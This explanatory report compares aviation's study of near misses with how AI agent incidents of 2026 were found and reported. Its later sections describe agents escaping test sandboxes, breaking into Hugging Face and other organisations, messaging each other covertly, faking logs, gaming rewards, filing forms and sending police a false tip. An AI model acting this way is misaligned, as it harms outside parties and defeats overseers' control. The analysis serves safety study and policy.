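These figures show that airlines with more nonfatal events had a slightly lower death risk. If nonfatal events predicted deaths, the figures would be positive, and probably highest for serious accidents. Barnett and Wang concluded that safety staff should learn all they can from such events, but that the counts don't help measure how safe an airline is.

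The test was weak, though, because the differences in death risk may have been luck. The large, long-established US airlines had 15 accidents that killed passengers between 1987 and 1996. USAir accounted for more than half of the total loss, counted in full planeloads. Barnett and Wang calculated that if all these airlines had been equally safe, the unluckiest would have had a share that large about one time in nine. In the previous decade, USAir's death risk had been about a fifth of the other airlines'.

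Fatal accidents are too rare to reveal even large differences between airlines. Suppose one airline averages one fatal crash per decade and another of the same size averages half that. In a given decade, the more dangerous airline would have more crashes only 47% of the time. They would tie 35% of the time, and the safer one would have more crashes 18% of the time. Barnett and Wang also compared only about ten airlines, so their correlation of −0.34 could easily be due to chance. Their result is a good reason not to rank airlines by their incidents, but it does not show that incidents and crashes are unrelated.

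In their comparison over time, reported incidents and accidents per 100,000 flights doubled at major US airlines between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. This comparison has a different problem, because some of the doubling was probably due to better reporting. Haunschild and Sullivan note in *Learning from Complexity* (2002) that a computerised surveillance system the FAA introduced in 1984 substantially increased the number of incidents reported.

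### Which events airlines improved after

Haunschild and Sullivan studied which kinds of experience help an airline have fewer accidents and incidents later. They took 1,346 accidents and serious incidents from the NTSB's database, covering 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Two people read the reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds.

In 1995, a Delta flight attendant was seriously injured because they had not sat down during severe turbulence. That accident had one cause, while a Southwest accident in 1997 had six. Birds entered an engine, the pilot rejected the take-off improperly, and a flight attendant ordered an evacuation without telling the captain, consulting colleagues or finding out where the suspected fire was. The airline had also failed to give all its crew members joint training.

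Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of causes with the formula −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores 0. An event with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. They compared each airline's rate of accidents and incidents with the variety of causes in its previous three years, adjusting for the airline's size, age, profits and number of earlier events, among other things.

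Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in variety, measured across all of an airline's recent events, was associated with 1.66 fewer per 100,000 departures. This is a large difference, since the average was 4.07.

One executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might help. Within a year, the executive's airline had two accidents that seemed unrelated. In one, a pilot took off without having the aircraft de-iced. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline looked for what they had in common and found that its culture put heavy pressure on everyone to depart on time. If both accidents had been pilot errors, it might simply have blamed the pilots.

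The benefit went mostly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The largest airlines did not improve after varied events of their own, but they did improve as the whole industry gained experience. Repeated problems of the same type helped airlines much less than varied ones. Airlines that had often faced a certain type of problem did not later have fewer of them, except in events with only one cause.

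The study analyzed accidents and incidents separately, testing whether varied accidents were followed by fewer accidents and whether varied incidents were followed by fewer incidents. It did not test whether varied incidents were followed by fewer accidents, the question on which the case for near misses most needs evidence. The result for incidents was also fragile, since only one of the two measures of variety was statistically significant, and only barely.

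Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, came closer to filling this gap by separating near misses from accidents. They studied 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with itself over time so that lasting differences between airlines could not distort the result. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses with obvious danger, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings, but not after those without clear signs of danger. The second group included faulty cockpit displays, a crew member becoming incapacitated, poor handling while slowing down after landing, crowded taxiways and false alarms.

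According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from a near miss only when it fit a recognised category and people knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. If this is right, airlines learn from near misses mainly where earlier crashes have shown the danger. Wrong-runway take-offs fit this pattern, since analysts found them in the records only after the crash at Lexington.

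But the near misses that airlines seemed to ignore may have been less dangerous, in which case studying them more closely would have prevented few accidents. The finding is an average, and some false alarms did get attention, such as the false terrain warnings that British Airways and CAST both worked on. Some of the improvement after accidents may also have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year.

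### When a lucky escape looks like success

Two of the same researchers, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, had earlier looked for a psychological reason why people fail to learn from near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes experiments they ran with imaginary space missions. In one task, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and wait. Those who learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. In another of their experiments, people judged a manager whose spacecraft had survived a design flaw by luck. They rated this manager much like one whose mission had gone smoothly, and better than one whose spacecraft was lost, although all three had made the same decisions.

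It is sometimes reasonable to take comfort from a safe outcome. Suppose the chance of failure in a storm is either 1% or 10%, and the two seem equally likely at first. One safe drive raises the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 52%, and ten safe drives raise it to 72%. Safe drives should therefore reassure people, but a single one should reassure them very little. If the rover had started to fail and then recovered by chance, they should be more worried than before.

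The way people describe a near miss also seems to affect how they judge later risks. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimated the danger of later hazards when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened made them more careful. Nobody in these experiments risked a life or a career, so the effect on a real flight crew could be smaller or larger.

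A landing at Burbank, California, on March 5, 2000, shows how the same habit can develop in aviation. The crew of Southwest Flight 1455 made a steep, fast approach to a runway that was short for their Boeing 737. Georgetown University reports that this type of approach had worked before. This time the aircraft went through a metal blast fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators thought the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway, so the same flying could have been taken for a success there.

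People who want to treat near misses as warnings may still disagree about what near misses mean. Madsen and colleagues cite a study of one month's surveillance data from four US airports, in which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Times within 3 seconds of a collision | Aircraft interactions | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
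|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Atlanta had the most events, but Memphis had by far the highest rate. (The university's article puts Atlanta's rate 31% above Minneapolis's, but by the article's own figures it is about 11% lower.) The researchers ask whether such numbers mean that an airport is more dangerous or that people there are better at moving aircraft close together. Answering that would require more information, such as whether anyone had to brake hard.

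### NASA's survey of pilots

None of these studies could count incidents reliably, because they depended on reported events. In 1997 NASA began a project to solve this problem, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. It would question a random sample of pilots, much as governments use surveys to estimate how many people smoke. *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, describes how the project worked.

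Interviewers telephoned airline pilots and asked how many hours and flights they had flown in a recent period, then how many times certain events had happened to them, including bird strikes, severe turbulence in clear air, cabin or cargo fires and total engine failure. Dividing the number of events by the flights or hours would give a rate. NASA tested how pilots remember events and arranged the questions to match. To protect pilots, interviewers did not ask when events happened or which aircraft were involved.

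NASA completed more than 25,000 interviews with airline pilots between 2001 and the end of 2004. It had also planned to question controllers, mechanics and flight attendants, and to hand the survey to another organisation to run permanently, but neither happened. NASA gave a web version to the pilots' union ALPA in January 2007, but the union never fully implemented it, and nobody had fully analysed the data.

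NASA then refused to give the Associated Press the results. It said that releasing them could affect the airlines' "commercial welfare" and public confidence in them, according to the House Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Members to NASA* (2007). In October 2007 the Associated Press reported that pilots had experienced more bird strikes, near midair collisions and runway incursions than other government monitoring systems showed, as SpaceNews later recounted. ABC News' *NASA Airplane Safety Report Stalled* describes an email telling people who had worked on the project to hand over their data and delete survey information from their own computers.

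At a hearing on October 31, members of Congress called NASA's reason for withholding the data unconvincing. The project had cost more than $11 million. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, agreed to release the data but said he did not trust them. He said they implied that unruly passengers were forcing four unplanned landings a day. Committee leaders then wrote to Griffin that taking up to a year to finish the release was unacceptable, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Air Safety Details Held Up*. They also asked why NASA seemed to guard the survey more closely than ASRS reports, which often name the airport and aircraft type. NASA posted 16,000 pages of hard-to-read documents on New Year's Eve.

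Robert Dodd, who had been the survey's principal investigator for seven years, defended it before Congress in *Statement on the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (Dodd, 2007). He said that every safety database contained errors, including the FAA's, and that his team had worked hard to clean this one. He also pointed out that some airlines had no flight-data monitoring or reporting programme of their own, so the FAA's existing sources could not replace the survey.

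Griffin seems to have been right about the data, though that doesn't justify withholding them. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council advised against using the public version to calculate rates or trends. Many pilots had reported implausibly large numbers of events or flights, and many had rounded their answers. The sample contained too many pilots of large aircraft and too few of small ones. Pilots could not have answered some questions without a later analysis of the flight. NASA had also removed detail from the public data to protect pilots' identities, for example by giving only the year of each interview. The Government Accountability Office called the project a successful test of the idea, but agreed that the data needed several adjustments before anyone could use them.

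One of those adjustments is for events that several pilots see. Suppose 100 airline flights include one near miss between two airliners. Each airliner has two pilots, so four of the 200 pilots on these flights, or 2%, could report it. Applying that 2% to the 100 flights gives two near misses instead of one, so the estimate would be twice the official count even if the official count were perfect. Pilots may well have had many more near misses than the government knew about, but the survey did not establish how many.

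### More reports from fewer events

Without a survey or automatic detection, a regulator has to judge safety from reports. The number of reports depends on both how many events happen and what share of them people report. In this invented example, both change.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 200 | 150 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% |
| Reports | 40 | 60 |

Events fell by 25%, so flying became safer, but reports rose by 50%. Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that the danger was growing. If the two years were swapped, events would rise by a third while reports fell by a third. Misreading the reports would then be worse, because nobody would be alarmed.

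Reporting rates change in practice. An analysis for the FAA estimated that 42% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife were reported between 2004 and 2008, and 47% between 2009 and 2013, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. At those rates, the same number of collisions would produce 12% more reports. ASRS's director told the Government Accountability Office that reports of wrong-runway use jumped after the Lexington crash in 2006. Pilots were presumably reporting the mistake more because they had learned how dangerous it was, not because they were making it more often.

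Reporting also affects the share of events that are serious. The FAA's *No Fowl Play* counts as a success the fall in damaging collisions from 6% of all wildlife strikes in 1996 to 3.7% in 2024. But if 60 of 1,000 reported strikes cause damage, and people then report more small birds so that the total rises to about 1,620, the damaging share falls from 6% to 3.7% even though no damaging strikes were prevented. The average weight of the birds in reports fell by 64% between 2000 and 2024, which suggests that this kind of change in reporting explains some of the decline. Airports also took measures to keep large birds away, and the FAA's earlier analysis found fewer damaging strikes, so reporting probably doesn't explain all of it.

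### The runway figures for 2025

The FAA's latest runway figures are only weak evidence against Heinrich's idea, even though severe incursions rose by 44% in 2025 while the total fell by about 1%. AVweb points out that there were only nine severe incursions in fiscal 2024, so a 44% rise would mean about 13. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, two years would differ by four or more about half the time. The same percentage rise from 50 to 72 would be much harder to dismiss as chance.

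Even the figure of 13 is uncertain, because the FAA did not say whether it was comparing fiscal or calendar years. It described the 2025 total as "over 1,600", but a 1% fall from the 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024 would leave about 1,740, so the FAA may have been using a different starting figure.

Changes in reporting probably explain little of the rise in severe incursions, because crews and controllers usually know when two aircraft nearly collide on a runway, and the event is hard to hide. Grading is a more likely source of error. Choosing between category B, which counts as severe, and category C, which does not, requires judgement. If the FAA had moved four events a year from C to B, that would explain the entire increase without changing the total number of incursions.

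The total is more affected by changes in reporting because it consists almost entirely of milder events. A 1% fall is also too small to indicate a real change, since chance alone could easily produce a 3% difference between two years with about 1,700 incursions each.

The two figures may also partly reflect different problems. Pilots' mistakes accounted for nearly 62% of all incursions in fiscal 2024. At Los Angeles in 1991 and Austin in 2023, the main danger came from a controller who had misjudged the traffic. Teaching pilots to read airport signs could therefore reduce the total substantially and do almost nothing to prevent another incident like Austin's. To find out whether mild and severe incursions share causes, the FAA would have to compare them across many airports. In March 2025 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency lacked an integrated way of doing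 this. The FAA was mostly using its incursion data to study one airport at a time, and its limited information about causes made broader analysis difficult.

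## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as warning shots

Nobody has settled whether aviation's mild incidents share causes with its crashes, and AI developers now face a similar question. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running programs or filling in web pages. During 2026, agents broke into several organisations' computer systems and sent unwanted forms to government websites. The harm was limited, and many people hope developers can learn enough from such failures to prevent a catastrophe.

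A warning shot is an AI failure that does limited harm but shows people that a much worse failure of the same kind is possible. OpenAI used the term for the most serious incident of the year, in which its agents broke into another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the break-in as evidence that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. An accident can also be a warning shot, as when the DC-10 lost its door over Windsor.

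### The argument and its critics

The hopeful argument has four steps:

1. AI improves gradually, so systems that can do limited harm arrive before systems that can do catastrophic harm.
2. The weaker systems sometimes fail in ways that people can see and survive.
3. Developers find the causes and correct them.
4. The corrections still work on later, more capable systems.

If every step holds, developers can avoid a catastrophe by repeatedly correcting problems, as airlines have done to reduce crashes. Developers sometimes act on very small signs. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, partly by piling on disclaimers to seem honest. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught it to do this.

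Sceptics doubt that people will agree on what a warning means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a fire alarm works partly because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving the building. He expected no event to do the same for advanced AI.

People may also learn the wrong lesson. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined years of accidents with driverless vehicles and military drones. In his scenario, developers notice that smarter systems have fewer accidents and conclude that making AI smarter makes it safer. That conclusion stops being true once a system is smart enough to behave well only while people can still stop it.

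People who understand a warning may still not act on it. The controllers at Reagan National understood theirs in 2013 but could not move the helicopter route. An AI company can slow down, but it may lose ground to competitors if it does so alone. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that the world would benefit from an effective way for the whole industry to slow down, and that this would require coordination between companies and governments.

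### When people found the 2026 incidents

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, July 19–20 | July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Claude broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, July 24 | July 27, except for one it could not reach | July 30 |
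| Claude broke into a fourth organisation's systems | January | Anthropic, August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Claude sent 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, by early October | Early October | October 9 |
| Claude sent police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic, September 28 | By October 9 | October 9 |

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. To measure their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, and it relied on a sealed test environment to keep the models off the internet. The agents got out and looked for the answers to the test, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

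The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of them already had the right answers by then. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading software also checked how they had found the answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On May 12, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in a shared internal service. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the messages and saw forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led other staff to a test whose agents were communicating this way, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service, and investigators discovered that agents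 had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes they had used and restarted its security tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not realise that the agents had been working together. Other employees had seen the messages in May and June, but the company had not passed this information to the people who most needed it. The FAA had a similar problem at Dulles in 1974, when its local staff had heard from United about the misread approach.

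Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in. OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was one of its own. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's internal systems, where they gained full control of a research cluster. An alert there on July 19 started an investigation, which linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

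OpenAI then locked away the research model that had caused most of the damage, paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. The June 27 test had continued, but staff are now expected to pause the activity when this software raises one of its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

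Two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. However, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026). That period includes the break-in but not the warnings of May and June, so the best evidence about why staff did not act on those warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

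On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. By the next day it had found three break-ins that nobody at the company had known about. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins either. OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor to look for the same problem, whereas United's warning in 1974 never reached other airlines.

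According to its instructions for these tests, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour.

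Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some others that also had internet access. The fourth break-in was among the missed runs, and Anthropic found it about seven months after it happened, while assembling records for METR to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a second search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

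Anthropic paused its security tests and built software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test and that the task is possible. The company admitted that months of earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

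Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a milder group of incidents, some of them on government websites. In one, agents sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department after their practice environments failed to load, according to Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that officials had not processed any of the 20 applications when Anthropic discovered them.

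The police tip came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

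A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than the break-ins, and says they had minimal effect on the real world. But it has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A new White House task force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents.

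### Five conditions from aviation

The aviation cases suggest five conditions that a small failure must meet if it is to help prevent a disaster:

- **Someone notices it,** as the United crew did in 1974 when they looked at the chart again.
- **People can survive it,** as everyone on the DC-10 over Windsor did.
- **It shares a cause with the disaster,** as the Windsor accident did with the Paris crash.
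- **There are enough cases to show a pattern,** as there were of wrong-runway take-offs before the crash at Lexington.
- **A fix arrives before the system changes.** Airliners fly for decades, so a better door lock can protect people for a long time.

### Noticing and surviving the failures

The table can include only incidents that somebody noticed. Most were discovered weeks or months late, after Anthropic had decided to search its records. On this evidence, the companies did not meet the condition in time to prevent further harm, and nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered.

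AI tests leave excellent records to search. Unlike flight data, these records often include written reasoning that may explain an action. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it probably slightly overstates how well the software would detect a new incident, since OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from this one.

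Unlike an aircraft, a capable AI might hide its failures. KEYT reported that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, one agent altered earlier records after someone challenged its actions. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins.

All of the incidents were survivable, partly because of luck. The false tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person if the spam filter had let it through. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and could have done far more damage with the same access if they had meant to cause harm.

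### Whether a catastrophe would have the same causes

The disaster OpenAI fears is a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Some of what OpenAI's agents did resembles an early form of this. Agents cooperated without permission, and some continued after writing that their actions were probably unauthorised, though others refused to take part. But those that took part had a narrow aim, and an agent that cheats on a test may not have the same fault as one that would resist human control.

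Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins by its models changed within six weeks. On July 30 it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's aims and conduct match what people intend. At the end of August it said the models had also explained away evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless. In September it reported an experiment in which it edited one test record to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. The model still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The original explanation, which was more comfortable for Anthropic, seems to have been incomplete.

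Outsiders also disagreed about what the incidents meant. One commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) in August said that Anthropic's agents had done exactly what people told them to do, and warned against describing them as if they had rebelled. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of disagreement, but both companies still changed their practices.

An experiment by Anthropic offers the best evidence for a shared cause. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the same simulations. A single fault in training may therefore cause both petty cheating and much more dangerous behaviour. But these were simulations run by one company, and a future catastrophe might have a different cause, so it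 is too early to say whether this condition is met.

The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July could also lead people to make the mistake Bostrom described. Only the newest of the three models stopped after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Even if the trend is real, it would not show that a much more capable model could be trusted.

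### One clear pattern, but no reliable rate

The cases so far are enough to show that agents often overstep their limits when they cannot complete a task in the intended way. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed in their messages came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In two of Anthropic's break-ins, Claude had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real one instead. The visa applications came after the practice environments failed. Even without knowing how common this pattern is, developers can remove impossible tasks and teach models to stop and ask for help.

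The evidence on how often agents do such things is much weaker. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. These rates are not comparable, because the institute deliberately allowed internet access and counted a wider range of behaviour. Anthropic's total also includes runs in which Claude may never have reached the internet.

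### Whether the fixes came in time

OpenAI's first fix failed within a day of the tests restarting. It closed particular routes to the internet, but the agents still had a strong tendency to look for others. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach had also been in training while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI later found that forbidden communication between agents had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. By July the habit may have been part of the model, in which case repairing the software around the model could not remove it. Aviation did not have this problem with the DC-10's faulty door, because an aircraft does not learn from its faults.

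Anthropic's changes after July were broader, but agents still sent 19 of the 20 visa applications in August, after the company had published its first report. The new precautions were mainly meant to stop agents from escaping test environments and attacking computer systems, so they may have done little to stop an agent from filling in a public form.

AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Anthropic's four break-ins, all within about seven months, involved four different models. A fix that works on one model may not work on the next, particularly if the next is better at finding ways around it. The companies have tried to gain time. OpenAI applied stricter monitoring to its more powerful Astra models, and in early December Anthropic postponed its next major training run until at least January 2027. The July fixes came too late to meet this condition, and the later fixes can't be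 judged without experience with the next generation of models.

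## Reporting schemes for AI near misses compared with aviation's

Most of what the public knows about the agent incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (November 30, 2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report, although governments want that to change. By then several governments had laws or guidance on reporting, and a group of technology companies had drafted a scheme modelled on ASRS.

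### What the law requires

No general US federal law makes companies disclose dangerous behaviour by their AI systems. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that narrower rules cover some of the consequences. A public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident that it judges important to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when certain personal data leak. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose if no data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed. A bill introduced in the House on June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

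California has gone further with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. In some cases they must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

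Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, told a state hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. A bill analysis from the California Legislature puts catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused damage on that scale.

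The agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. Mission Local reports that dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can be reportable in California, but only outside an evaluation. A spokesperson for the emergency office told the same outlet that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That position is sensible for an office that prepares for disasters, but it means the state will receive reports of few of the small failures that might help prevent them.

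The hearing's transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), suggests that the law had produced little by August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the office's portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the state a summary about every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but these summaries cover potential harms rather than incidents that have already happened.

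*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's law, the RAISE Act, defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them, and creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects that computing power is a poor guide to an agent's danger, which also depends on how independently the agent works, where people use it and what tools it has. It cites researchers in Toronto who showed in June that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

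The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to regulators. These are events that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Wei and Heim (2025) find this definition somewhat ambiguous in a RAND study, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) argues that companies should also report less serious events, and cites a wiki incident that fell below the EU's threshold. Australia is considering rules that could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*).

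### What GovAI would change

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules. The first two would require companies to report near misses and to report incidents that happen during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California.

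GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach, but only on OpenAI's terms. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An NTSB investigation of an airline would normally start with those questions.

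The brief also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in, but nobody connected it to OpenAI for another four days. Other recommendations are to specify which data developers must preserve and to try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Finally, developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they had made them, which ASRS has never had the power to do, and the rest of the industry would learn the lessons.

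### Control near misses

In October 2026 three federal agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The agencies were NIST, the government's standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has set. Such actions count even if they affect nobody outside the company, but not if a hacker tricked the agent into them, because then someone directed the agent. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. For example, an agent might try to reach the internet and fail only because a firewall blocked it,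 or staff might leave a test environment online by mistake and disconnect it before any agent notices.

Aviation separates accidents from incidents by the harm they do. The agencies instead ask whether an agent broke a control, so a control near miss can be much further from disaster than two jets passing 150 feet apart in fog. Companies could have a great many such near misses to study. They may also count them differently, because the agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and leave severity scores for future work. The FAA similarly lacked a standard definition of close encounters, which made counts of them near Washington hard to compare.

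Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the three agencies want companies to preserve the evidence after an incident, look for root causes, and strengthen their controls before restarting the agents. Companies can also report incidents and near misses to the agencies, but they face no consequences if they take none of these steps.

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October, has used stronger language, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing how companies report incidents to the government.

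### SAFE and FLARE-AI

Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the industry's main proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), and published the draft for comment on August 4. The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*.

SAFE's members would report cases in which an AI system breaks into someone else's system, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A member that thought the target was a simulation would still have to report, so Anthropic's break-ins would have counted. The draft sets these deadlines:

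- Members tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and tell customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, a detail reported by Cybersecurity Dive.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

These deadlines would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within about a day of linking the intrusion to its own agents. The longest delays in 2026 came before anyone noticed a problem. No reporting deadline could have shortened the seven months Anthropic took to find its fourth break-in.

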